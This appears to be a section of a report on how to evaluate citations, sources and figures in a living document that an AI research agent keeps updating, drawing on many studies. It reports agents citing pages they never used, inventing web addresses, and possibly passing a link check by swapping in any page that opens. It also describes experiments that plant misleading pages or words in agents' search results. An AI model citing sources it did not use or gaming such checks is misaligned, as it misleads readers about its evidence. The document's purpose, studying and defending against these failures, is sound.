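Citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation

Claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

The tracker makes 40 claims and cites sources for 36 of them, and those sources support 33. Citation faithfulness is therefore 33/36, or 92%, as in the earlier FACT example, while claim groundedness is 33/40, or 82.5%. If the agent deletes the citations from the three unsupported claims but keeps the claims, citation faithfulness rises to 33/33, or 100%, even though the document is no more reliable. Claim groundedness stays at 82.5%.

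Agents with similar scores on one measure can also have different scores on the other. On one of Mr Dre's three question sets, OpenAI's o4-mini agent and DR Tulu had similar citation faithfulness, at 64% and 65%, but their claim groundedness was 29% and 46%. OpenAI's agent left many more claims without a citation.

Both scores depend on what the judge reads. In Mr Dre, a small model summarised each page first, so a sound citation could fail because the summary left out a figure. The judge also compared each claim only with its own citations, so a true claim without a citation counted as ungrounded.

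### Did the agent use the page it cites?

A model may draw a fact from its training or from one page, then cite a different page that confirms it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this problem from missing support and reports that up to 57% of citations in its test did not reflect genuine use of the source. The paper uses "faithfulness" only for genuine use, so its figure isn't comparable with the measure defined above.

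Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of its sentences onto the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that he plays the Joker. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

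The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on questions based on other web pages. Three agents that other teams had trained from the same model to search and answer correctly did about the same or slightly worse. However, the words planted in the passage were a fragment of the claim, so the test measures attraction to matching words more directly than which source the model used. Larger models may also behave differently.

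*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model's input and output aren't enough to determine whether it used a source. The study looks inside the model, but evaluators of commercial agents usually can't. A log of opened pages provides partial evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, yet it was one of the two systems that overstated their evidence least. Search results often include excerpts, so an agent may have read enough without opening the page.

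A reader checking a claim cares more about whether the cited source supports it than whether the agent used that source, but an agent maintaining the document has to consider both. If the agent took Cedar's capacity from a newspaper but cited the grid operator's register, a later correction in the newspaper won't prompt it to re-check the claim, because the tracker has no record of the newspaper.

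### Invented and dead addresses

A cited web address may fail because the page has disappeared or because the model made the address up. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine to tell these cases apart. Their software requested every address and, when a request failed, searched the archive for a copy from any date. They classed the address as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it had none.

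They checked about 23,000 addresses in answers from ten systems to the DeepResearch Bench questions. These are five of the systems:

| System | Failed to open | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |

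About two thirds of the failed addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent pointed to dead pages, which an archived copy can often replace. Every failed address from GPT-4o was invented, so the claims beside them had no traceable source. These systems are old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Failure rates also vary by subject. In a second test, Rao and colleagues collected 168,000 addresses from three newer models' answers to questions in 32 fields, and 8.2% failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

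The archive doesn't hold every page, and a real page that it never saved counts as invented, which would make the published rates of invention too high. Rao and colleagues nevertheless consider these rates lower bounds, partly because they excluded pages that block automated requests. It isn't clear which effect is larger. New pages are a particular problem for a tracker, since the archive may not yet have last week's press release.

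An evaluator who has the agent's log can run a better test. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare the cited web addresses with a list of those the system retrieved. If an address is missing from that list, the agent cited a page it did not retrieve, and the model may have invented the address or remembered it from training.

Rao and colleagues also gave models a tool called urlhealth, which tests addresses and looks up failed ones in the archive, and let them correct their citations over several rounds. On 435 questions, the share of failed addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5 nano finished with 7.5%, because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

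The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 such addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds generally, the tool misses one or two dead addresses in every hundred it checks, which is more than the failures it confirmed.

An agent can also pass the tool's test by replacing a dead link with any page that opens, so the evaluator should check whether every replacement supports the cited claim.

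### Working links with unsupported facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, applied all three checks to reports by 14 models on 130 research questions. Software paired each sentence with its citations and retrieved the pages. LLM judges then decided whether each page was on the subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The results for five models were:

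| Model | Link works | Page on the subject | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An evaluator who tested only the links would rank GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus 4.5, although its citations supported the facts far less often.

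Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the models could use their tools. Working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, but support fell:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that reads more pages gets worse at tracking which fact came from where. A tracker that accumulates sources every month could have the same problem, unless the agent reads only the new material and the passages it affects.

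### Could the scoring explain the low support?

The judge that checked whether a page was relevant read only the page's first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. The study mentions this limit only for that check. If the judge of factual support received the same shortened text, it would have marked a claim as unsupported whenever the evidence appeared further down the page. That would produce high relevance scores and low support scores, as in the table. The effect would be largest for long registers and annual reports.

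The way the software assigns citations could also lower the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to any earlier sentences without one. Suppose the tracker contains this passage: "Alder has 400 MW. It is the largest battery in the country. Its owner plans to expand it [1]." If the cited page mentions only the planned expansion, one sentence passes and two fail. But the writer may have meant the citation to cover only the last sentence, in which case the first two are missing a citation rather than citing a page that doesn't support them.

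When a sentence has two citations, the judge checks the sentence against each page separately. If one page gives Birch's capacity and the other gives Cedar's, a sentence that states both correctly can fail both checks.

These features could explain part of the fall in support if more searching leads to longer pages, more sentences per citation or more sentences that combine sources. The results don't show how large that part is. The samples also look small. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's scores with 50 tool calls are exactly what 49 checked citations would give.

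The gap between working links and supported facts is probably real, since Mr Dre also found that much of what agents cite does not support their claims. But the percentages depend heavily on the procedure. The FACT method, for example, gave two commercial agents citation accuracies above 80%. An evaluator of a living document should therefore use the same procedure throughout a chain. To see how much the scoring matters, the evaluator can have the judge recheck 50 failed citations with the full text of every page the sentence cites, and count how many verdicts change. Requiring the tracker to cite a source in every factual sentence removes the need to guess which sentences each citation covers.

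### Tracing an error to the step that caused it

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A bad citation may come from any of these steps.

Hirsch and colleagues trace a faulty sentence backwards. They first compare it with what the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator reproduced its input correctly, they find the passages it relied on and examine the agent that wrote them, and so on until they find the mistake or reach the original page. They distinguish four kinds of error:

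| Error | Example from the tracker |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | A note gives Cedar 250 MW, but the report says 280 MW |
| Reliance on uncited input | The report uses a figure from a note that names no source |
| Missing citation | A note cites the register, but the report repeats the figure without the citation |
| Incomplete citation | A claim rests on two pages, but the report cites only one |

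In Nvidia's AI-Q system, tested on 20 questions, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had adequate support. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 70% of its errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. The researcher agents made mistakes in 71% of their sampled sentences, compared with 31% for the orchestrator, but many of those sentences never reached a final report. A developer who looked only at each agent's error rate would probably make the mistake of fixing the researchers before the orchestrator.

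Short extracts from single pages were the most reliable material, with mistakes in only 3.8%. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator these extracts instead of the researchers' notes, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. The quality grades barely changed. However, each average has a standard error of three to four points, so the improvement is uncertain. Individual verdicts are also uncertain, because the automatic labels matched human ones for 76% of 50 sentences.

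One of the other systems, MS-Agent, had adequate citations for only 28.5% of sentences. Some of its citations pointed to the system's own notes instead of web pages. Chen and Bao built their updating agent on MS-Agent, but they used different models and added software that converts references to notes into numbered web sources, so the 28.5% figure doesn't apply to their agent. However, they graded quality with RACE, which does not check citations against the cited pages, so a similar fault could have gone unnoticed.

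The log should also record why the agent failed to read a page. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates technical failures, such as missing pages and sites that block automated access, from the agent's own mistakes, such as relying on search excerpts without opening the page and adding claims that the evidence doesn't contain. When a site blocks access, the agent needs another route to the source, while a better prompt or model may help with its own mistakes.

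### How much of a source the writing model needs

A model can't cite a page accurately if it never sees the relevant passage. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had one small model write 63 research briefs and varied how many characters of each source it received. The model worked either with papers that its search had found or with the papers that human authors had cited on the same question. Citation faithfulness rose in both cases:

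| Characters per source | Papers found by search | Papers cited by human authors |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 37% |
| 800 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

With 1,500 characters of each source, the model supported its claims equally well from either set of papers. But when it relied on its own search, it cited only about 40% of the papers that the human authors had used, regardless of how much of each source it saw.

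Longer excerpts may not always help. Chaganti cites an earlier study, *WebCiteS*, in which replacing selected excerpts with full pages made citations worse. This is compatible with Chaganti's finding, because cutting every source off after 400 characters often loses the relevant fact, while a full page can make it hard to find. A well-chosen passage may work better than either. Chaganti's results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and automatic judges, so the best length for a larger model could be quite different. For an updating agent, the results support storing the relevant passage with each claim, with enough surrounding text to preserve its meaning.

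### What can go wrong between versions

A citation that was sound in January can fail later for several reasons:

| What happens | Example from the tracker | What the evaluator should check |
|---|---|---|
| The page disappears | Alder's developer closes the site that announced its opening | Whether the saved copy supports the claim |
| The page changes | The register lowers Birch's capacity from 350 to 330 MW | Whether the claim agrees with the current page |
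| The agent edits the sentence under an old citation | Elm's opening year changes from 2029 to 2030, but the citation still leads to the article that gave 2029 | Whether the cited page supports the new wording |
| The citation moves to another claim | The agent inserts a sentence about Cedar between a claim about Birch and its citation | Which claim the citation now covers |

Dead links accumulate even when an agent makes no mistakes. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study that found a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared. A missing page doesn't make Alder's opening year false, so the agent should keep the claim and cite an archived copy or another source. For a claim that may change, such as Elm's status, the agent needs a current source.

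When an agent edits a claim but keeps the old citation, the source may no longer support the claim. This is easy to miss because the link still works and the page is still on the subject. Such edits may be one reason citation quality fell after most revisions in Mr Dre.

Citations can also end up pointing to the wrong source when an agent edits numbered references by hand. If it adds a source near the top of the list and renumbers only part of the text, [4] may point to a different page from before. Chen and Bao forbid the agent to edit the finished report. Instead, it edits the underlying chapters, where each citation is linked to a stored note, and software assigns the numbers afterwards. This keeps each number matched to the right address, but the agent can still link a sentence to the wrong note.

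### Re-checking with saved copies

When the agent reads a source, it should save the text it received, the address, the date and the passage that supports each claim. Hirsch and colleagues likewise check citations against the page text in the system's log. Checking against the saved text avoids failures caused by paywalls, pages that load differently for different software, or later changes to the page.

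The saved copy shows whether the citation was sound when the agent read the page, and the current page shows whether it is sound now:

| Saved copy supports the claim | Current page supports the claim | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The citation is sound |
| Yes | No | The page has changed, and the claim may be stale |
| No | Yes | The agent cited the page before it supported the claim, or the saved copy is incomplete |
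| No | No | The citation never supported the current wording |

An evaluator that checks only the current page can't distinguish a citation that was accurate until the page changed from one that never supported the claim. Whether the source was reliable is a separate question. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability.

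After each update, the evaluator should check every claim whose wording, citation or source text has changed, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample can reveal mistakes from earlier versions, errors by the judge and changes to source pages that the software missed.

Suppose 12 of the tracker's 36 cited claims need checking because of changes, and the evaluator samples 6 of the remaining 24. The judge finds support for 9 of the 12 and 5 of the 6. The estimated number of supported claims is then

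9 + 24 × (5/6) = 29

and the estimated citation faithfulness is 29/36, or 81%. Simply pooling the results would give 14/18, or 78%, because changed claims make up two thirds of the checks but only a third of the cited claims. With a sample of six, one different verdict moves the estimate by 11 points, so it is better to combine several months before drawing conclusions.

If an evaluator checks a new random sample of 6 of the 24 claims each month, a particular bad citation has a 25% chance of being found in any given month and an 18% chance of still being unchecked after six months. If the evaluator instead puts the claims in random order and checks six a month without repeats, they will check every claim within four months.

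### Testing the rule for re-reading a source

Chen and Bao use a filter that takes little compute to decide which re-downloaded sources a language model should examine. Software compares each page's characters with those in the saved copy and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The language model examines the changes only if the score is below 0.9.

They don't give their exact formula, but a common one is

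similarity = 2M / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two texts and M is the number of characters that match in order. For the tracker's sources, it would give results like these:

| Source | Change | Similarity | Does a model examine the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of 10,000 characters | Birch's capacity goes from 350 to 330 MW | 0.9999 | No |
| Register of 10,000 characters | A new note of 500 characters announces Elm's cancellation | 0.98 | No |
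| Notice of 300 characters | Elm's status goes from "planned" to "cancelled" | About 0.98 | No |
| News page of 3,000 characters | The article is the same, but links to other stories replace half of the text | Below 0.9 | Yes |

The filter skips all three changes that matter and sends the irrelevant one to the model. A higher threshold wouldn't solve this, because one changed digit on a long page still gives a similarity close to 1. Even in a short notice, a word that reverses the meaning may be only a small part of the text.

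Chen and Bao instruct the writing agent to keep sentences word for word if their sources are unchanged, so a missed change would leave an outdated claim in place. Birch would stay at 350 MW, with a citation that the system had just marked as unchanged. Chen and Bao's replay could not measure how often this happens, because it did not reproduce changes to old pages.

The same instructions handle failed downloads more carefully. If a site times out or blocks the request, the agent marks the source as unverified and keeps the claims. It may drop or qualify a claim only when its sole source returns an error meaning the page is gone. This prevents the agent from deleting half a table because of a temporary fault. However, a source could stay unverified for a year while the claim citing it goes out of date, so the evaluator should count how many updates in a row have failed to retrieve each source.

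A better filter would compare the pages line by line and give the model every changed line, however few there are, and nothing else. Ordinary software can do the comparison at almost no cost. The software should also search for the saved passage behind each claim. A claim needs a new check if its passage is gone. Even if the passage is still there, the evaluator can't yet assume that the page supports the claim, because the publisher may have added a correction at the bottom.

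The evaluator can compare the two filters by planting changes in saved pages, such as an altered digit, a reversed status or a correction added at the end. The share of these changes that leads to the right revision measures how well each filter works. Pages where only the menus or advertisements have changed show how much unnecessary reading each filter causes.

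## Judging the sources themselves

A citation can represent its source accurately and still mislead the reader, because the source is biased, outdated or not in a position to know. Suppose the tracker lists Elm's opening year as 2029 and cites the developer's website. The link works and the page supports the claim, but the developer has an interest in sounding confident and may not have ordered the batteries yet.

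### A record for every source

A short record stored with the saved copy of each page makes it easier to judge how much the page is worth as evidence. For a newspaper article about Elm, it could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Publisher | Regional newspaper belonging to a national media group |
| Type | News article |
| Date | 14 May, no later changes |
| Original source? | No |
| What it relies on | The developer's press release of 12 May, through a news agency |
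| Corrected, retracted or superseded? | No sign of it on 1 June |

The first three fields are usually visible on the page. It is harder to find out what an article relies on, since newspapers don't always credit a press release. If nobody can tell, the entry should be "unknown", and the evaluator shouldn't treat the article as original.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that keeps such a chain of origin for each claim. The system raises the confidence assigned to a weakly supported claim only if an independent chain also supports it. In eight control cases, including chains with a shared upstream source and chains from the same model family, the system correctly left the confidence unchanged. The paper presents this mainly as a check that the rules work, and the rules still depend on someone recording the origins correctly.

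The last field requires an online search. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models, without internet access, on 161 well-known retracted articles. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. A battery tracker will cite few scientific papers, but it can use the same field to record a corrected press release or an annual report replaced by a newer edition.

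### Fitness for a particular claim

A publisher's general reputation is a poor guide to whether it can support a given claim. The grid operator's register is probably the best source for Cedar's capacity, but it won't show that Elm's bank has withdrawn.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, took a step towards rating fitness. They collected answers from ten models with web search to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and examined about 761,000 citations. A grid gives each combination of ten subjects and six source types a score from 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 counting as failures. Wikis and forums score 5 for programming, where sites such as Stack Overflow carry authority, but 1 for medicine. A separate score measures whether the page supports the text that cites it.

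| | Unsuitable source type | Little or no support from the page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1% | 12.3% |
| All ten models | 27.1% | 30.6% |

GPT-5 chose suitable sources but often misreported them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse. However, the researchers extracted the cited text differently for each company's models. For OpenAI's, they took two sentences around each citation, which may include a claim the citation wasn't meant to support. This could account for some of GPT-5's 42.3%.

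In medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of citations came from unsuitable types of source, compared with 21.1% in other fields. Checking only the answers can miss differences in source quality. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

The suitability scores are partly a matter of opinion because the researchers chose them. As a check, 100 specialists, ten for each subject, rated the same combinations. Their average ratings correlated with the researchers' scores at 0.94 and never differed by two points or more, but a difference of one point can turn a pass into a failure. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable experts might choose other values. When they changed the pass marks, the ranking of the models stayed much the same in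 five of seven variations. The ranking is therefore more dependable than the figure of 27.1%.

A bigger limitation for a tracker is that the grid gives a company's website the same score for every claim on a subject. These examples show why the claim matters too:

| Claim | Well-suited source | Poorly suited source |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar has a capacity of 250 MW | Grid operator's register | Blog that names no source |
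| The developer has cancelled Elm | Developer's announcement | Register last updated before the announcement |
| Elm will open in 2029 | Independent engineer's progress report | Developer's promotional page |
| Residents near Elm oppose it | Minutes of a public meeting | Developer's press release |

A developer is the best source on what it decided, but a weak source on whether it acted on time. An evaluator can therefore rate a source separately for each claim, as strong, usable or weak, by asking how the publisher could know the claim is true and whether the publisher benefits if readers believe it. The evaluator should give a one-line reason for each rating so that a second person can disagree with something specific.

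Models can't yet make these ratings reliably. *RAGCap-Bench* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to pick out the less credible sources from a list. They found exactly the right set in 10% to 40% of questions, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 35%. Models often accepted a page that looked informative even when its origin was doubtful. The spacing of the scores suggests there were only about 20 such questions, so small differences between models mean nothing, but even the best result leaves a lot for a human to check.

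### Pages that AI has written

Language models have written some of the pages that AI search engines now cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a commercial detector, classed about 16% of these as AI-generated. The rate ranged from 7% of the pages ChatGPT cited to 28% of those Copilot cited.

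The researchers tested Pangram before relying on it. It correctly cleared 200 human texts from before 2022 and caught all 200 texts that they had generated with recent models. It did much worse on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material, missing 31.4%. If it misses the same share everywhere and never flags human writing, the true share is

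16% / (1 − 0.314) = 23%

This is why Allaham and Diakopoulos call their 16% a lower bound. But they could not confirm that AI had written all 105 articles. If people wrote some of them, Pangram missed fewer AI articles than it seems, and 23% is too high. The test for false alarms is also limited, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would have a 13% chance of clearing 200 in a row. Texts from before 2022 also can't show how the detector treats articles that people wrote and then polished with AI. A figure between 15% and 23% seems reasonable for the pages the researchers could read.

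An AI-generated page may be accurate, but the problem for a tracker is that it can only repeat what others have published, because its author has not visited a battery or phoned a developer. The field that records what a source relies on is therefore more useful than the detector's verdict. Evaluators also can't count on publishers to label these pages. The researchers found no statement of AI involvement in a sample of 200 pages that Pangram had flagged.

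### What one misleading page can do

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how research agents respond to a credible-looking page that supports a false conclusion. They used the 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and placed the pages only in the agents' search results, so the public never saw them. They ran two open-source agents, each with three different models, and counted a failure only if the final report endorsed the false conclusion.

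None of the reports did so without a misleading page, but 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more misleading pages made little difference: the rate was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, however, the rate rose from 27% with one page to 54% with three.

Apparent authority did matter, as these results with three misleading pages show:

| Institution named on the pages | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
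|---|---|---|
| High authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority | 46.2% | 8% |

A page's appearance affected the open-source agents more than the institution behind it did. Pages written like research papers misled them in 61.0% of reports, and pages written like social media posts did so in 37.5%.

Timing had the largest effect. When the misleading material arrived at the start of the research, 40.5% of reports adopted its conclusion, and when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report, 85.5% did. An agent that adds a late story just before it finishes an update may run a similar risk, although the experiment did not include updates.

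The researchers made sure that the pages reached the agents, so 54.7% does not estimate how often ordinary research will go wrong. More worryingly, five models with web access had recognised every one of these pages as misleading when asked to check it by itself, but the agents did not check well enough while working on a larger task. Telling one agent to verify its evidence lowered its failure rates from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. A separate check of the finished report brought them to 20–58%.

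### Five articles, one source

The usual defence against a bad source is to look for a second one, but this helps only if the second source is independent. Suppose the agent finds five articles that support the claim "Elm will open in 2029":

| Article | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| News agency story | Developer's press release |
| National newspaper | News agency story |
| Regional newspaper | News agency story |
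| Trade website | Press release and a call to the developer |
| Energy blog | Trade website |

All five pages lead back to the developer, so the claim has one source. The agent should cite the press release itself and write "the developer expects Elm to open in 2029". A sixth page, the grid operator's connection schedule, also gives 2029, but it counts as a second source only if the operator assessed the date itself rather than copying it from the developer's application. An engineer's report based on a site visit would count as a second source.

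Copying of this kind is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many originals were missing from the sample. The researchers labelled 150 of the matching pairs. In 52, both outlets carried the same agency story; in 40, they had the same owner; in 22, they had licensed the same content; and in 8, they reproduced the same press release. Most of the rest were false matches, such as pages with identical login notices.

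Models can mistake such copies for confirmation. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by one news report or by three identical ones from different outlets. The table shows how often each model accepted the claim:

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
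| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models were far more likely to accept a claim after reading it three times, and a note that the copies shared a source made no clear difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when given the note. It rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted most of them after a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the three copies as one source.

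A better remedy is to remove the copies before the model reads anything. In a simulated news stream, showing each model only one report from each detected group of copies lowered its acceptance rate by 10 to 24 percentage points for copied false claims and by at most 4.2 points for true claims.

### How well software finds the copies

Comparing short runs of words works well for reprints. The method that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of lightly edited copies. But that isn't enough to count sources automatically. If the press release about Elm has five such copies, and the detector misses each one independently, the chance that at least one will look like a new source is

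1 − 0.92⁵ = 34%

With ten copies it is 57%. The same method caught none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

For reworded copies, the researchers compared names, dates, figures and quotations instead:

novelty = items in the later article that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later article

They treated a novelty below 0.4 as a sign of copying. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. It was much weaker on human journalism, catching just 17% of 63 pairs in which two articles came from the same source. Journalists who rewrite a press release usually add something. If 6 of the 12 items in the trade website's article on Elm come from its call to the developer, the article's novelty is 0.5, and the test would pass it as independent even though the same company supplied the information in the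 release and the call.

Software can therefore save the evaluator from reading obvious reprints, but a person still has to trace the origin of any claim that matters. In the tracker, those claims might be the opening dates and financing of unfinished projects, but not Alder's opening year.

### When the document becomes its own source

An agent that updates a document repeatedly may treat its own previous version as evidence. If January's tracker mistakenly gives Cedar's capacity as 280 MW, and a new article gives 250 MW, the agent might report that two sources disagree. The evaluator should not count the previous version or the agent's notes as sources.

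The agent can also find its own error repeated in outside sources. For example, a blog copies the 280 MW from the tracker in March, an AI-generated page copies the blog in April, and in May the agent finds two pages that "confirm" its figure. If a page first gave the figure after the tracker did and names no other source, that page can't count as confirmation. A shared unusual error or rounding is stronger evidence of copying than the publication dates.

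Repetition may also help an old claim survive. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts from two sources. Most preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's information appeared twice, all 13 favoured it over the government's. This happened only when the text itself was repeated. If two users shared one copy, the models still preferred the government. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

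These models had to choose an answer without reasoning, so a current research agent may be better at resisting repetition. But an agent can still see a stale figure three times, in the document's previous version, its own notes and a copied article, and see the correction only once, in the register.

A third danger is that the agent never re-examines a source after citing it. In January, a blog may be the only page that mentions Elm's site, so the agent cites it. By June the planning authority has published the full application, but the sentence about the site hasn't changed, so nothing prompts the agent to replace the blog. Chen and Bao's instruction not to search again merely to reconfirm unchanged chapters would leave such sources in place. One solution is to re-examine the weakest few sources at every update, whether or not their claims have changed.

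An evaluator can plant all three problems in a fixed collection of documents. The January version contains a wrong figure, a later document copies it, and a better source appears unannounced. The agent passes if it corrects the figure, doesn't count the copy and adopts the better source.

### Source measures across versions

Some problems become visible only over many updates. These invented figures show a tracker that has cited more pages every month without finding much new evidence:

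| Measure | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 12 | 30 |
| Original sources | 8 (67%) | 9 (30%) |
| Pages from the three most-cited publishers | 6 (50%) | 18 (60%) |
| Median age of sources for claims that may change | 2 months | 9 months |
| Retracted or superseded pages cited without a warning | 0 | 2 |

The share of original sources fell by more than half, although their number rose by one. Reporting both is best, because an agent could raise the share just by deleting newspaper articles. A low share may be typical of research agents. Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) found in *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* that OpenAI's and Google's agents relied mostly on surveys and summaries when reviewing research on African languages. They rated only six reports, and did the rating themselves, so this is more an observation than a measurement.

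Allaham and Diakopoulos measured concentration by publisher with the Gini index, which is 0 when every website receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all. The index was 0.68 across the four search engines, and the top 25 websites received 23.8% of all citations. The index is a poor choice for a tracker because it compares only the publishers that the document cites. If every citation led to the developer's website, the index would be 0, the same as for perfect equality. The share of citations that go to the few most-cited publishers avoids this problem, though a high share may be harmless if the most-cited publisher is the grid operator.

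The age of a source matters mainly for claims that may change, so the table leaves out the rest.

For retractions, *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes the score

R = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim)

If 2 of the tracker's 36 supporting citations lead to retracted works, R is 0.94, a high score that understates the problem. The paper points out that a system citing broadly from the medical literature may score about 0.998 simply because retractions are rare. A list of the affected claims is more useful to whoever has to fix them. Including superseded pages, as in the table, extends the proposal beyond science.

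No published benchmark appears to follow any of these measures through a chain of updates. Researchers have measured source types, AI-generated pages and concentration in single answers. The retraction score is only a proposal, as is comparing versions by the number of independent sources per claim, the share of original sources or the age of sources. There is no accepted value for a good tracker, and the evaluator will learn more from a sudden change between two versions than from any one figure.

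## Checking the numbers

An agent can cite the best available source and still get a number wrong, because it has to copy the figure, convert its unit and often combine it with other figures. Software can easily check much of this work because it can repeat a calculation exactly.

### Sorting errors by cause

*DeepFact* (2026) classifies errors in deep research reports, with a single category for distorted numbers. That is enough to count these errors, but a developer fixing the agent also needs to know how each one arose.

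Suppose the tracker is still running some years later, when the country has many more batteries. Last year's figure was 4.0 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of MW) in operation, equal to 8% of the country's peak demand of 50 GW. The grid operator now reports 4.6 GW. The agent could get this update wrong in at least seven ways:

| Cause | Error in the new version |
|---|---|
| Copied wrongly | 4.9 GW in operation |
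| Wrong unit or scale | 4.6 MW in operation |
| Wrong date or population | 4.6 GW "including home batteries", which the operator doesn't count |
| Real figure attached to the wrong thing | 1.2 GW in operation, when that is the capacity under construction |
| Wrong arithmetic | Growth of 13%, from dividing the increase by 4.6 instead of 4.0 |
| False precision | Growth of 15.00%, from figures with one decimal place |
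| Derived figure not recalculated | 4.6 GW in operation, still described as 8% of peak demand |

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) found that AI agents made several of these mistakes on their own. The agents revised research papers, and two auditing models then checked a random sample of 300 numbers that the agents had added or changed. Both models judged about 4% of the numbers wrong. One agent reported a difference of 48 percentage points when the data showed 48 out of 200 attempts, or 24 points. Another counted 14 data series, although two of them were variants of the other 12. Most of the errors were small and plausible, so a reader would be unlikely to notice them.

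### The check, step by step

1. Extract every number together with its unit, date and subject. "4.6 GW of grid batteries were operating at the end of June" gives the value 4.6, the unit GW, the date 30 June and the subject "grid batteries in operation". Phrases such as "doubled" and "nearly a tenth" count as numbers too.
2. Normalize the results, so that 4,600 MW and 4.6 GW become the same value.
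3. Find the figure in the cited source and compare all four parts.
4. Recompute every total, share and growth rate from its inputs.
5. Apply a tolerance chosen in advance.

For most figures, a sensible tolerance accepts a printed number if the source's value rounds to it:

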